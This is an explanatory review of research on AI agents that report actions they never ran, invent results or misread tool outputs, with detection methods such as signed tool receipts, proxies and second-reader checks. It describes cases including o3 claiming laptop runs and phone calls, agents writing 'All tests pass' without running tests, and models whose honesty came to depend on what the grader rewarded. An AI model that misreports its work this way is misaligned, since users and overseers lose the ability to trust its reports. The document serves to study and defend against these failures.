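The systems differed much more in how often they invented results than in their total failures. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures, with 1,396, and Qwen3.7-max had the most, with 1,818, only 30% more. But the judge found invented results in three of Claude Opus 4.8's runs and in 36 of Qwen3.7-max's, twelve times as many. The totals barely reflect this difference because invented results are a tiny fraction of all the failures.

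Other faults were common in all eight systems. In 72.1% of all runs, the report described a method that the code didn't implement, and in 60.5% it made claims that no run supported. Fei and colleagues found that unsupported claims occurred at nearly the same rate in each system, while invented evidence was much rarer in the strongest ones. Switching to a stronger model might therefore eliminate most invented results but barely reduce unsupported claims.

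These counts also depend on the judge. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts on 50 runs (kappa 0.75), but that figure covers all 45 kinds together, and Fei and colleagues don't report how accurate the judge was on each one. A few mistakes could noticeably change a count as small as three, but they are much less likely to explain the gap between three and 36.

### When a good check looks like a failure

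Pooled counts can also hide whether a remedy works. Suppose a batch of agent-written papers contains 100 departures, of which 10 are never-run actions. A developer adds a check that compares every claimed action with the trace, and it catches 94% of the never-run actions. On average this removes 10 × 0.94 = 9.4 departures, so the total falls from 100 to 90.6. A benchmark that counts only the total will show a 9.4% improvement, and the developer might well abandon the check even though it has eliminated almost all never-run actions.

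The improvement might not be noticeable in the total. If departures occur independently, a total of around 100 typically varies by about ten from one batch to the next, so a drop of 9.4 could be mistaken for chance variation. A separate count of never-run actions would fall from about ten to one or none, which would be easy to notice.

More generally, the fraction of all departures that a check removes is

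R = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + s₃c₃ + s₄c₄

where each *s* is one type's share of the departures and each *c* is the fraction of that type the check catches. In the example, s₁ is 0.10, c₁ is 0.94 and the other three *c* values are zero. If never-run actions made up 60 of the 100 departures instead, the same check would remove 56.4% of them and look like a great success. A much weaker check can also come out ahead. If 50 of the original 100 departures were altered numbers, a tool that caught only a quarter of them would remove 12.5 and beat the check that catches 94% of its target.

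Pass rates for whole papers are even less sensitive. In *Into the Unknown*, 68 papers falsely claimed completed work. If a tool removed all of those claims and changed nothing else, the 90 papers that didn't match their code would still fail, so at most 24 more papers could pass. In practice, removing the false claims would probably remove some mismatches too, but the pass rate alone couldn't show how many false claims the tool had removed.

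Separate counts also need suitable denominators. The ag
s' papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could process automatically contained an average of 147 decimals and percentages each, and a typical paper probably describes far fewer runs. Even a careful agent could therefore produce more altered numbers than never-run actions, simply because it has more chances to get a number wrong. Dividing the altered numbers by all the numbers reported, and the never-run actions by all the actions claimed, gives error rates that a developer can compare.

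## Actions that were reported but never run

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce found 71 transcripts in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop. A language model has no laptop, so those runs could not appear in any trace. Users noticed similar claims. A blog post by thezvi, *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, quotes a user who was looking for somewhere to get oatmeal. o3 claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds to check details about a coffee shop, but it had invented the details.

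o3 is now several generations old, but the habit did not disappear with it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* gives pretending to have completed a task as an example of the most common failures in deployment. The best recent models do this much less. Of the 68 papers in which Lee and colleagues' judge found false claims of completed work, Claude Opus 5 wrote 11 and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote two, with 15 papers each. GPT-6-Astra wrote only one, although it was also the judge.

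### False claims in everyday coding sessions

Most never-run actions are mundane. In one of the developer sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, an agent reported, "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." Its trace showed some file reads, three edits and a command that displays the state of the repository, but no push. Likewise, the agent that wrote "All tests pass" had only searched the test files and had not run them.

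Other reports gave counts that nothing in the trace could confirm, such as "modified 39 files" or "added 62 new tests" in sessions with a handful of edits and a commit. These are harder to classify because a single command can change many files, so a short trace doesn't prove the count wrong.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the agents may well have believed they had reached the state they described. That reading is milder than the laptop example supports, and their data can't confirm it. The data also don't show how common these claims are, because the hand-checked sample contained only claims that simple matching rules could not settle.

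### How an agent comes to claim an action it never ran

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them varies a lot. The best-supported cause is tool failure. The agent needs a result to continue, the tool returns an error, and the model writes what a successful call would have returned.

In the hotel case from *HINTBench*, an address lookup timed out. The previous lookup had returned a street address in Miami Beach, and the agent made up an address in the same format for the missing hotel, adding that the location was "confirmed to be directly on the beach". But the benchmark's creators made most of their faulty runs by inserting errors into correct ones, so their examples illustrate how a failed call can be reported as a success but don't show that models produce such reports unprompted.

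Other studies do show this. Chen and colleagues found in their logs that agents had replaced the results of crashed experiments with simulated ones. In *Epistemic Guard*, Maxwell (2026) deliberately provoked failures and collected 60 replies from two open-weight models. The replies followed tool calls that succeeded, acted on the wrong target, returned an error, were rejected or crashed partway. In 26 of them, the model claimed something that the record of the calls did not support. Because the faults were induced, this proportion is weak evidence of how often models make false claims in ordinary use, though the models produced these false claims themselves.

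A second possible cause is how the harness recognises a tool call. The model writes the call as text in a set format, and the harness detects the format, stops the model and runs the tool. If the model gets the format wrong, a simple harness may treat the call as ordinary prose and let the model continue. The most likely next text is a tool output, so the model writes one itself and continues as if a tool had returned it. Harnesses that reject malformed calls with an error make this less likely.

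Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces from three models by hand and found malformed tool calls and loops in which a model kept generating text. Neither finding shows that the models went on to invent tool outputs. Some models also avoided a suitable tool and inferred the answer. One task asked for particular lines from a file too long for a model to count through reliably. If an agent guesses those lines and reports that it retrieved them, the retrieval is a never-run action even though the tool was working.

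#### Imitating the signs of completion

A model can also learn this behavior from its own context. Avi Cavale, founder of the AI development platform Quarterback, describes a case in TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*. In long coding sessions with heavily compressed histories, a model began to report actions it hadn't taken. When asked to close an issue, it replied, "Done — issue #377 is now closed." It hadn't called any tool, and the issue was still open. In fresh sessions, the same model called the tools correctly.

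The developers suspected that the model could no longer distinguish actions it had taken from actions it had only described. They added a text marker to each summarised turn to list the tools the model had called. The model started writing the markers itself, still without calling the tools. Its false reports then went into the compressed history, where they looked exactly like the true ones and gave it more examples to copy.

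The model was continuing a pattern in its context, as language models readily do; nobody had trained it on these markers, despite the article's title. This explanation fits the difference between long and fresh sessions, but the two also differ in other ways. The article is one developer's account of one system and gives no counts or controlled comparison.

#### Reporting the plan

Coding agents often announce what they will do before they start, and an agent may later report the announced steps as completed ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for this by reducing each plan, trace and report to a sequence of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then calculated

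(LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)) / |R|

where R is the report, P the plan, L the log of tool calls and |R| the number of steps in the report. LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the greatest number of steps that two sequences share in the same order. The index is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did.

The index had a median of zero across 2,327 sessions, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

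Part of that correlation is built into the formula. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the plan is a subsequence of the log, so the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan. The index can therefore be positive only if the agent skipped or reordered a planned step. The result is compatible with agents reporting abandoned steps as done, but it is weaker evidence for this than the correlation suggests. The six action types are also too coarse to show whether any particular step was falsely reported.

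#### Checking against the wrong list

Some agents check their work before reporting it, but the check can be faulty. In one run from Lee and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical kernels at two settings of a parameter, 6 and 7. Its launch script included these families only at setting 7. The agent then wrote a second script to check for missing runs, but that script took its list of expected runs from the launch script.

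The checker reported "41/41" runs complete and no missing outputs, and every run on the launcher's list had finished. But the four planned runs at setting 6 were not on that list, so nobody had scheduled them. The agent kept trusting the checker in later reviews and never compared its results with the original plan. If a paper based on such a check describes the whole plan as carried out, it reports four runs that never happened, even though every tool worked and every output was accurate.

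The cause is well documented here because the scripts show where the four runs disappeared. Lee and colleagues found a more general weakness, lenient self-verification, in 58 of the 64 runs they inspected by hand. In these runs, the agent treated a limited check as proof of something broader or accepted a result despite contrary evidence. Not all of these cases led to a false claim about an action.

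#### What training rewards

Training could encourage all of these habits. If a grader reads an agent's report but not its trace, "All tests pass" earns the same reward whether or not the tests ran. OpenAI trained its o-series models, including o3, with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Such training might make a model's honesty depend on what the grader rewards.

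Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on intermediate versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed the two. Any difference between the copies' behaviour would show how far the model followed the grader rather than the leadership.

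In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The beliefs made little difference to the honesty of an early version of o3 but a large difference to that of a late version.

This is causal evidence that a model's honesty can come to depend on what it expects the grader to reward. But neither test involved reporting an action that never ran, so they don't show that the same thing explains "All tests pass". Deliberate lying is probably not the usual explanation either. Tekofsky notes in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that experiments have caught models stating an intention to lie and then lying, but that this is rare.

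### Looking the action up

Whatever the cause, a reader can detect a never-run action by searching the trace for the tool call that would have carried it out and checking whether that call completed. For "Pushed changes to remote" to be true, the trace should contain a push command that succeeded. Another agent in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample wrote "Committed merge resolution", and its trace supports the claim because it contains the merge, the edits and the commit.

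The search is easy when the claim names a file or a command. Simple matching rules settled 45% of the claims in that study. Claims about outcomes, which made up about a third of the total, are harder to check because a reader first has to decide what would count as verifying a claim like "the bug is fixed".

The LLM judge that handled most of the remaining claims was far too lenient. Among the 99 claims checked by hand, it accepted 37 that the human coder rejected and rejected only seven that the coder accepted. Their agreement was not much better than chance, with a kappa of 0.19. The judge may have accepted actions that only resembled the claimed one, since traces contain many of these. For example, it may have counted a search of test files as support for a different claim about tests.

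A lenient judge is most harmful when checking for actions that were reported but never run. It will pass a false claim whenever the agent did some related work, which is also when a human reader is most likely to believe the claim. A stricter procedure would require the judge to cite the tool call that supports each claim, so that software could confirm the call exists and completed.

### Tool receipts, step by step

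Any lookup depends on a trustworthy record. An agent with access to the command line might be able to edit the log of its own calls, and so might a compromised tool. Signed receipts are meant to prevent this. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that works as follows:

1. The model requests a tool call, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness writes a receipt with a unique ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few facts from the output, such as the senders of emails. It adds one hash of the tool's input and one of its raw output. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one character of the data changes it.
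3. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key.
4. The harness stores the receipt and sends the model the tool output and the receipt's ID. It never sends the key.
5. The model writes its reply and tags each factual claim with the ID of the receipt that supports it. It also labels the claim as, for example, a direct observation or an inference.
6. A checker looks up each ID, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the receipt.

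The signature in step 3 is

HMAC-SHA256(key, ID | tool name | input hash | output hash | time)

HMAC is a standard method for computing a code from a message and a secret key. Without the key, the model can't compute a valid code for a call that never happened, and it has almost no chance of guessing one among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

In practice the signature would rarely matter, because if the model cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the checker finds nothing under that ID. An unsigned log would expose the false claim just as well, provided the model couldn't write to it. The signature becomes useful when something other than the harness can edit the stored receipts.

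The printed formula omits the number of results, although Basu lists it among the fields that the signature protects. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change "3 emails" to "5 emails" without invalidating the signature. The output hash would still reveal the change, but only if the checker kept the original output and recounted the emails.

#### How many errors the receipts caught

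Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish. Six hundred had no errors, and the other 1,200 contained six kinds of error, with 200 examples of each. The table matches each kind to the nearest of the four types of departure.

| Inserted error | Nearest type | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | Never-run action | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | Misread output | 91.3% |
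| Wrong fact, such as a name or price | Altered number, if the fact is a number | 89.1% |
| Wrong count of results | Altered number | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a tool's output | Confabulated interpretation | 82.3% |
| Citation of a web page the agent never fetched | Never-run action | 78.4% |

The system also raised false alarms on 4% of the error-free scenarios. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the detection rates for the six kinds of error, which were equally common, average 87%.

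Receipts did much better than methods that examine only the text, which makes sense because an invented tool call can read exactly like a real one. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging differences caught 38% of the invented calls, and a classifier trained on features of the reply caught 65%.

The 94.2% is probably still too optimistic for real reports, because Basu created the errors by editing correct replies. Basu invented tool calls by inserting references to call IDs that didn't exist, which is what the checker searches for. A sentence like "All tests pass" has no ID, so the checker has to rely on the model's tags or infer what the sentence implies. Claude included the tags in about 92% of replies, GPT-4 in 88% and open-weight models in 85%. The system treats an untagged reply as having no evidence, which is safe but would flag many accurate replies.

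### What a valid receipt leaves open

A receipt shows that a call ran, but the call may still have been the wrong one. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) tests agents on tools that return errors and irrelevant results. In one example, a user asked an agent to text the last person who had messaged them. The message lookup failed with an error suggesting a narrower search. The agent instead opened the contacts, chose John Hill because he was listed first, called the messaging tool to text him and reported that the message had been delivered. The paper classes this as a false report of success. If the messaging call completed, the harness would sign a valid receipt for it, but the receipt would not show that the user had never asked to text John Hill.

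Checking receipts would also fail to catch the missing kernel experiments. If the harness had signed everything in that run, it would have valid receipts for all the work behind the "41/41", but none would show that the plan had called for four more runs. To find the missing runs, the checker would need the plan as well as the trace.

Every call must also pass through the harness. Basu's system can't issue receipts for the steps of an outside agent, such as a web-browsing service that returns only its final answer. It has to check those steps indirectly, by fetching the cited pages again or repeating the calculations. Maxwell's system records calls with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, but an agent with direct command-line access can bypass it. Many coding and research agents have such access and do most of their work on the command line.

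A record of a command may not be enough to confirm everything the agent reported. If one command launches ten training runs, the harness issues only one receipt, so confirming that all ten finished requires checking the output or the files the runs produced. A tool that wrongly reports success causes a similar problem, because the harness signs whatever the tool returns.

### Preventing the false claim

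The simplest remedy is for the harness to print the list of completed calls, which it already has, and leave the model to explain the results. The developers in the TechNewsWorld article adopted part of this idea by replacing the text markers with evidence from the separate channel that carries tool calls. The model can't produce this evidence by writing prose, and the developers kept it when compressing the history. The article presents this as the solution but gives no figures for how often the false claims occurred before or after.

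A harness can also block unsupported claims before the user sees them, and this approach has been measured. Maxwell's proxy sorts calls by whether they completed, were reported as failed by the tool, were rejected by the server before running, or crashed partway. Only a completed call can support a claim that something is done. A small language model then looks for such claims in the agent's draft reply, and software matches them to the receipts. If a claim has no match, the agent gets the draft back with an explanation and tries again.

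On the 60 replies from the live test, this system caught 25 of the 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 acceptable replies. Without the receipts, it would have flagged 24 of those 34. A version that used fixed text patterns instead of the language model caught none of the unsupported claims.

Maxwell accepts the false alarms because each leads to only one retry, while a missed claim can corrupt later work. That trade-off looks worse when false claims are rarer than in the test. If 5 of every 100 replies contained one and the error rates stayed the same, the system would flag about 41 replies, of which only about five would contain a false claim. Six of the 13 false alarms came from unfamiliar tool names, which a developer can add to the system. The other seven were honest statements that the agent had tried something and failed. Rejecting those discourages reports that the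 filter should protect, so this needs fixing before anyone relies on it.

Clearer error messages might prevent some false claims. An agent that receives an empty field or a cryptic code can more easily assume success than one that receives the message "the email was not sent". *TurnCost* provides some indirect evidence that wording matters, since its agents were more likely to narrow a query when a truncation notice advised them to. *Beyond Perfect APIs* scored seven models' responses to errors on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.72 when a system failed completely and 2.77 when a feature was limited and the message hinted at a workaround. But the two situations called for different responses, so the gap can't be attributed to the wording. A proper test would give the same agents the same failures with clear and unclear messages, then count the false reports.

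Checking for missing runs requires a list of planned runs that doesn't come from the code under test. An agent could write this list before creating the launcher, and the harness could compare it with the completed calls at the end. In the kernel experiment, this would have revealed the four missing runs immediately.

Training is the least certain remedy. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early proof of concept that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. An agent trained this way might admit that it had never run the tests. But Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a model that has learned to follow its grader may confess only when confessing is likely to be rewarded. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the grader the trace along with the report, so that a false "All tests pass"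 no longer earns the same reward as a true one.

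## Outputs that were received but misread

An agent can receive the right data from a tool and still report something the data doesn't support. Barke and colleagues annotated 170 failed runs and found that a misinterpreted tool output was the decisive error in 52 of them, compared with 17 for invented information. The share was 20.5% in the customer-service runs and about a third in each of the other three groups. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents misread outputs in general, and some of the misreadings may never have reached a report.

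### Ways to misread an output

In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 1,298 questions about real tool responses from services such as hotel booking and company filings. The responses were tens of thousands of characters long and written in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields inside nested records. Kate and colleagues then examined 50 wrong answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B by hand.

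One common error was reading the right field from the wrong record. For example, when the question asked for the area of one type of hotel room, the model gave the area of another. Models also confused fields with similar names. The response for hotel rooms had three fields for the room's name, "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy", which held different values, and models sometimes returned the wrong one.

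Agents can also misread identifiers. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) examined a research assistant that searches a digitised historical archive in New York. The archive numbers both its documents and its page scans with plain integers, and all but two of its 17,807 document numbers are also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. An agent once cited a document number as a scan number, and the reference worked but led to the wrong item.

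An agent can also mistake a truncated result for a complete one. The archive's date search returned at most 20 documents, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772 documents from 1920. An agent that writes "the archive has 20 documents from 1920" has misread the output, while "the search returned 20 documents" would be accurate.

Another of the archive's tools printed "Searched the FULL text" although it had stopped after a million characters. An agent that repeats this has read the output correctly, but the output is false. The claim is not a departure by the four tests, and only a change to the tool will correct it.

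Agents can easily mistake empty and default values for data. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 biology resources that agents reach through a platform called ToolUniverse. One resource is a database of metabolic models, which returns an empty "organism" field for a model whose organism is listed elsewhere on the database's website. An agent that reports the organism as unknown is wrong, because the interface only failed to return it.

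A default value can cause a worse error. Suppose the binding program in the earlier invented example prints 0.0 whenever it fails to score a variant, and this happens on A's third run. If the agent averages −8.2, −7.9 and 0.0, it gets −5.4 for A, compared with −7.2 for B. The agent has reversed the result by treating the failed run as a measurement, and B now seems to bind more strongly because its score is more negative.

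The agent may also get a score's sign, unit or scale wrong. Singh and colleagues found that agents misinterpreted scores or biological states from ChIP-Atlas, a database of experiments on proteins that bind DNA. In a study of a geochemistry simulator, an agent saw "Talc: 23.333 mol" and concluded that talc had dissolved more than any other mineral. The figure was the amount of talc left at the end, and the change was in another column.

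Misreadings by the agent were a small share of the 91 failures that Singh and colleagues confirmed. Of those failures, 77 arose in the databases' programming interfaces or in the code that connects them to the agent. But the researchers looked for failures by comparing documentation with implementation, a method better suited to finding faulty tools than misreadings by the agent.

Long outputs make misreading more likely. As Kate and colleagues lengthened the tool responses from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large. When they cut each response to the parts needed for the answer, accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. They had to know the answer to do this, so the gain is an upper limit. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably handle long outputs better.

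### A simulator that printed each answer twice

The talc example comes from *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026), which traces where agents lose a correct result between the tool and the answer. The agents used PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. It is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.

The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions, each about one quantity from a simulation, such as the pH after adding an acid. The team started with 200 questions, re-ran them all and dropped 42 with faulty answers or wording. In the numerical questions, the wrong options typically differed from the right one only in the last digit, so the agents couldn't answer by estimating.

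PHREEQC writes its results to a long report. On request, it also writes chosen quantities to a separate file, with more digits. The main comparison was between two ways the harness delivered the report. It either put the report directly into the agent's context or gave the agent a table of contents and let it choose which sections to open.

#### Three stages between the simulation and the answer

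The team re-ran all 11,007 simulator calls from 5,773 logged runs and searched every tool output the agents had received. For the 137 numerical questions, this allowed them to calculate three rates without a human or LLM judge:

- *p*, the share of runs in which the agent's own simulation printed the correct value;
- *s*, the share of those runs in which the agent saw the value;
- *c*, the share of the runs in which it saw the value that ended in the correct answer.

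Accuracy is then

accuracy = *p* × *s* × *c* + *u*

where *u* is the share of all runs in which the agent answered correctly without having seen the value, for instance by picking the nearest option. The table gives the rates for GPT-5.2 under four conditions.

| How GPT-5.2 received the report | Report unopened | Computed (*p*) | Seen (*s*) | Used (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its context | 0% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
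| Table of contents | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| Table of contents, with an instruction to round correctly | 55.1% | 66.4% | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| Table of contents, with an instruction to use the report | 0% | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% |

With the report in context, *p* × *s* × *c* is 0.650 × 0.966 × 0.953, or about 60%. With the table of contents, it is 0.625 × 0.907 × 0.824, or about 47%. The agent computed the correct value about equally often in both conditions, and most of the drop came from runs in which it saw the value but chose another option.

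In one example, the question asked for the pH after a reaction step in which sulfuric acid is added to pure water, and the options included 2.750 and 2.751. GPT-5.1 set up the simulation correctly and requested a separate output file. PHREEQC's report gave the pH as 2.751, while the separate file gave 2.75065. The table of contents pointed to the right section of the report, but the agent opened only the separate file. It then truncated 2.75065 to 2.750 instead of rounding it to 2.751, and so chose the wrong option.

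When given a table of contents, GPT-5.2 left the report unopened in 60% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53%, GPT-5.4 in 42% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 10%. In some runs, the value the agent saw would round to the right option but truncate to a wrong one. GPT-5.2 chose the truncated option in 26 of 35 such runs, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of 35.

#### Holding the simulation fixed

An agent may set up its simulation differently when it expects a different kind of output, so comparing whole runs leaves some doubt about the cause. To remove that doubt, the team stopped each of GPT-5.2's runs on 131 questions at its first successful simulation. They then continued each run from that point three times under each condition, without letting the agent run the simulator again.

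The agent answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the report in context and 61.8% with the table of contents. The difference was 9.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 14.5). It was just as large for reports short enough to fit whole in the context, so report length doesn't explain it.

#### Two instructions

Bad rounding probably doesn't fully explain these errors, because they persisted when the team told the agents to round to the nearest value at the options' precision and not to truncate. GPT-5.2 still chose the truncated option in 17 of 25 runs where it could, and GPT-5.1 in 14 of 19.

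A different instruction told the agents to copy the authoritative values from PHREEQC's report exactly as printed. The GPT models then almost always opened the report, and when they saw the correct value, they answered correctly about 99% of the time. GPT-5.2 returned to roughly the accuracy it had with the report in context, but GPT-5.1 stayed about five points below. Putting the report in context whenever it fitted had a similar effect without a special instruction.

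The comparison is imperfect because the successful instruction also warned that the agents' own files could match a neighbouring option. The team tried only one wording of each instruction and ran the GPT models without setting a reasoning effort. Still, the contrast is strong evidence that the choice of file mattered more than the agents' knowledge of rounding.

Accuracy alone can hide the problem. GPT-5.4 had the same habit, but switching to the table of contents barely changed its overall score because the model also computed the right value more often. Telling it to use the report raised its accuracy by about eight points.

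For comparison, a PHREEQC user with eight years of experience answered 75 of the questions. The user got 60 right and two wrong, and chose no answer for the other 13 because no option matched the simulation or the question lacked information. The user had trouble setting up the simulation rather than reading its output.

### Which type is the truncated answer?

Under the four tests, the answer 2.750 is an altered number. The simulation ran, and the agent correctly understood 2.75065 as the pH, but it changed the value when writing its answer, since rounding to three decimal places gives 2.751. Leaving the report unopened is not a departure, because an answer of "2.75065" would still have matched the trace.

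The type of error alone doesn't identify the remedy here. To find the one that worked, a developer would have to check which file the agent had read. Someone who saw only the answer and the digits in the agent's file would naturally try to improve the agent's rounding, which didn't work.

In some of the study's runs, the agent also misread outputs. It had computed the correct value but never saw it, because it had skipped the report and its own file held a different quantity. For example, the file might give the logarithm of a substance's activity (its effective concentration), and the agent would treat that as the quantity in the question. Better rounding can't correct this kind of error.

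The multiple-choice format exaggerates the harm from truncation, since a difference of 0.001 in pH would rarely matter in a paper. But GPT-5.4 still left the report unopened on 97 of 145 questions when they were asked without options.

### Checking what the agent understood

A signed receipt can't reveal most misreadings, because it shows only that a call ran and what it returned. In the binding example, the agent could have a valid receipt for every run and still read the scores backwards.

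Basu's receipts caught most false reports of "nothing found" because each receipt stores the number of results. A receipt exposes a misreading only if the claim conflicts with something the receipt records. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) links each claim to a stored source, but the study relies on independent annotators to judge whether the cited passage supports the claim.

#### A second reader

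A second reader, either a person or another model, can check whether the agent misread an output by working from the raw output alone. Withholding the agent's explanation keeps the second reader from adopting its interpretation, but the output must contain enough information to expose the error.

Jeffries tested this with false answers such as "The archive contains exactly 20 documents". Three models judged whether the tool output supported each answer. The outputs omitted a search limit, the total number of matches or the fact that a page number was an estimate. The models accepted the false answers in all 90 judgements. When Jeffries added the missing information to the outputs, the models rejected the same answers all 90 times.

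The question put to the second reader also matters. In another test, Jeffries gave verifiers 46 false answers that agents had actually written. Verifiers who saw only the tool output accepted nearly all of them, whether asked if the answer was supported or if it was correct. When the missing facts were supplied separately, they still accepted 61% when asked about support but none when asked about correctness. A second reader therefore needs the tool's output, documentation and any known limits, and should judge whether the claim is true.

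#### Recomputing the claim

Software can check some claims by recomputing them from the raw output. In one of Barke and colleagues' examples, a shopping assistant looked up a product and reported "11 available T-shirt options". Their diagnosis tool generated a check that counted the available options in the lookup result and showed that the agent's number was wrong.

Such checks made the tool's LLM judge better at recognising misreadings. On the customer-service runs, it correctly labelled 67% of the misinterpreted outputs when it had only a checklist of failure types, and all of them when it also saw which checks had failed. This is encouraging, but a misinterpreted output was the decisive error in only eight of those runs.

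Rerunning the tool, as in the PHREEQC study, can show whether the agent ever produced the value it needed. This works best with deterministic tools that take little compute. It won't settle what a value means, since a binding program will print −7.2 again however the agent interprets it.

#### Changing the output

A developer can also change the tool's output and see whether the report changes as it should, but the change has to target the suspected mistake. Swapping A's and B's scores in the binding example would expose an agent that ignores the scores. It would not expose one that has the sign backwards, because that agent would also switch its answer, from B to A instead of from A to B.

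A developer can test for the sign error by keeping the scores and reversing the note, so that it says more positive scores mean stronger binding. A careful agent will then change its conclusion, but one that always treats higher scores as better will give the same answer as before, which shows that it isn't using the note. The developer should use a copy of the run, so that the false note never reaches a real report.

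### Making outputs harder to misread

Tool developers can prevent many misreadings by printing what the agent would otherwise have to guess. To measure this, Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same results in two wordings, an original that left out an important fact and a repaired version that stated it. The table shows how often the agents made a false or unsupported claim with each wording.

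| What the original wording left out | Original wording | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|
| The limit on how much text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| The number of matches it had not listed | 62% | 0% |
| The fact that a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Some of the repaired outputs also included instructions for the agent on handling the information, so the improvement may not come from disclosure alone. But the changes are easy to make, and three of the four effects are very large.

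Labelling identifiers did little to prevent agents from misreading them. The user had asked for a scan number, but the output contained only a document number and a link. Even when the output labelled the document number, agents usually gave it, or part of the link, as the scan number. Only seven of 120 answers correctly said that the output contained no scan number. A scan viewer that rejected document numbers would at least make this mistake visible.

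#### Cutting and simplifying long outputs

Where a harness cuts a long output affects which fields reach the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* measured a harness that cut results at a fixed length. One field reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls, while another field in the same results reached it in 99.3%. In a replay with results of increasing size, a row-aware method preserved every field. The harness should still state how many rows it left out, or the agent may mistake the remaining rows for the full result.

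A description of the output's structure can also help. When Kate and colleagues supplied a schema, which lists the fields and their data types, accuracy rose by up to 12%. The schema helped all 15 models when they wrote code to extract the answer, but only seven of them when they read the response directly. If a schema lists a field only as "number", the model can't tell from it whether the value is a percentage or a fraction, so developers should add units and state whether a higher score is better. None of these experiments measured how much these additions would help.

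Processing tool output with code helps an agent answer questions that combine several records but hurts when the question is about a single value. When GPT-4o wrote code instead of reading the responses directly, 40% of its answers to multi-record questions went from wrong to right and 2% went from right to wrong. For single-value questions, 1% improved and 14% got worse. An agent should probably use code to count and filter but look up single values directly.

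*FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses a helper agent that can reformulate tool outputs for the main agent. The system improved performance by up to 27%, but it chooses among several helpers, so we can't tell from this figure how much the reformulation contributed.

#### Making failures explicit

Tools should also distinguish an empty result from a failure. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends replacing empty output with a message such as "(completed with no output)", so the agent doesn't mistake a successful command for a failed one.

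The opposite mistake, treating a failed call as a success, is more dangerous. It can happen because a tool may report success but return an empty, corrupted or truncated result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) compared these unsignalled failures with ones the tool reports, such as timeouts. Whether the failure was signalled accounted for almost all the variation in how agents responded to failed calls, which suggests that developers should make sure a failed call never looks like a success.

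If the tool itself can't be changed, software around it can add the warning. The system in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) checks whether a result has the properties it should have. When a check fails, it keeps the raw result and attaches a notice of what is wrong. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reports that this raised success from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models on ToolMaze, a benchmark that deliberately causes tools to fail. Success on ToolMaze depends on recovering from the failure, so this is only indirect evidence about misread outputs.

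#### Where the error message appears

Woo, Conde and Reviriego found that the position of an error message affects what an agent does next, even when the guidance stays the same. They tested 13 open-weight models with errors that called for a retry, a corrected call or a report to the user. When a temporary error appeared in the usual place, inside the tool's output, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

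Adding a sentence of guidance helped most models, and so did moving the error into a separate note, but moving it could also make a model do worse. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors when they appeared in the usual place. When the harness removed the failed call from the conversation and added a note to the user's earlier message, the model stopped only 2% of the time. When the harness kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time.

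The researchers built this last method into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, it raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark of longer tasks that includes silently corrupted results.

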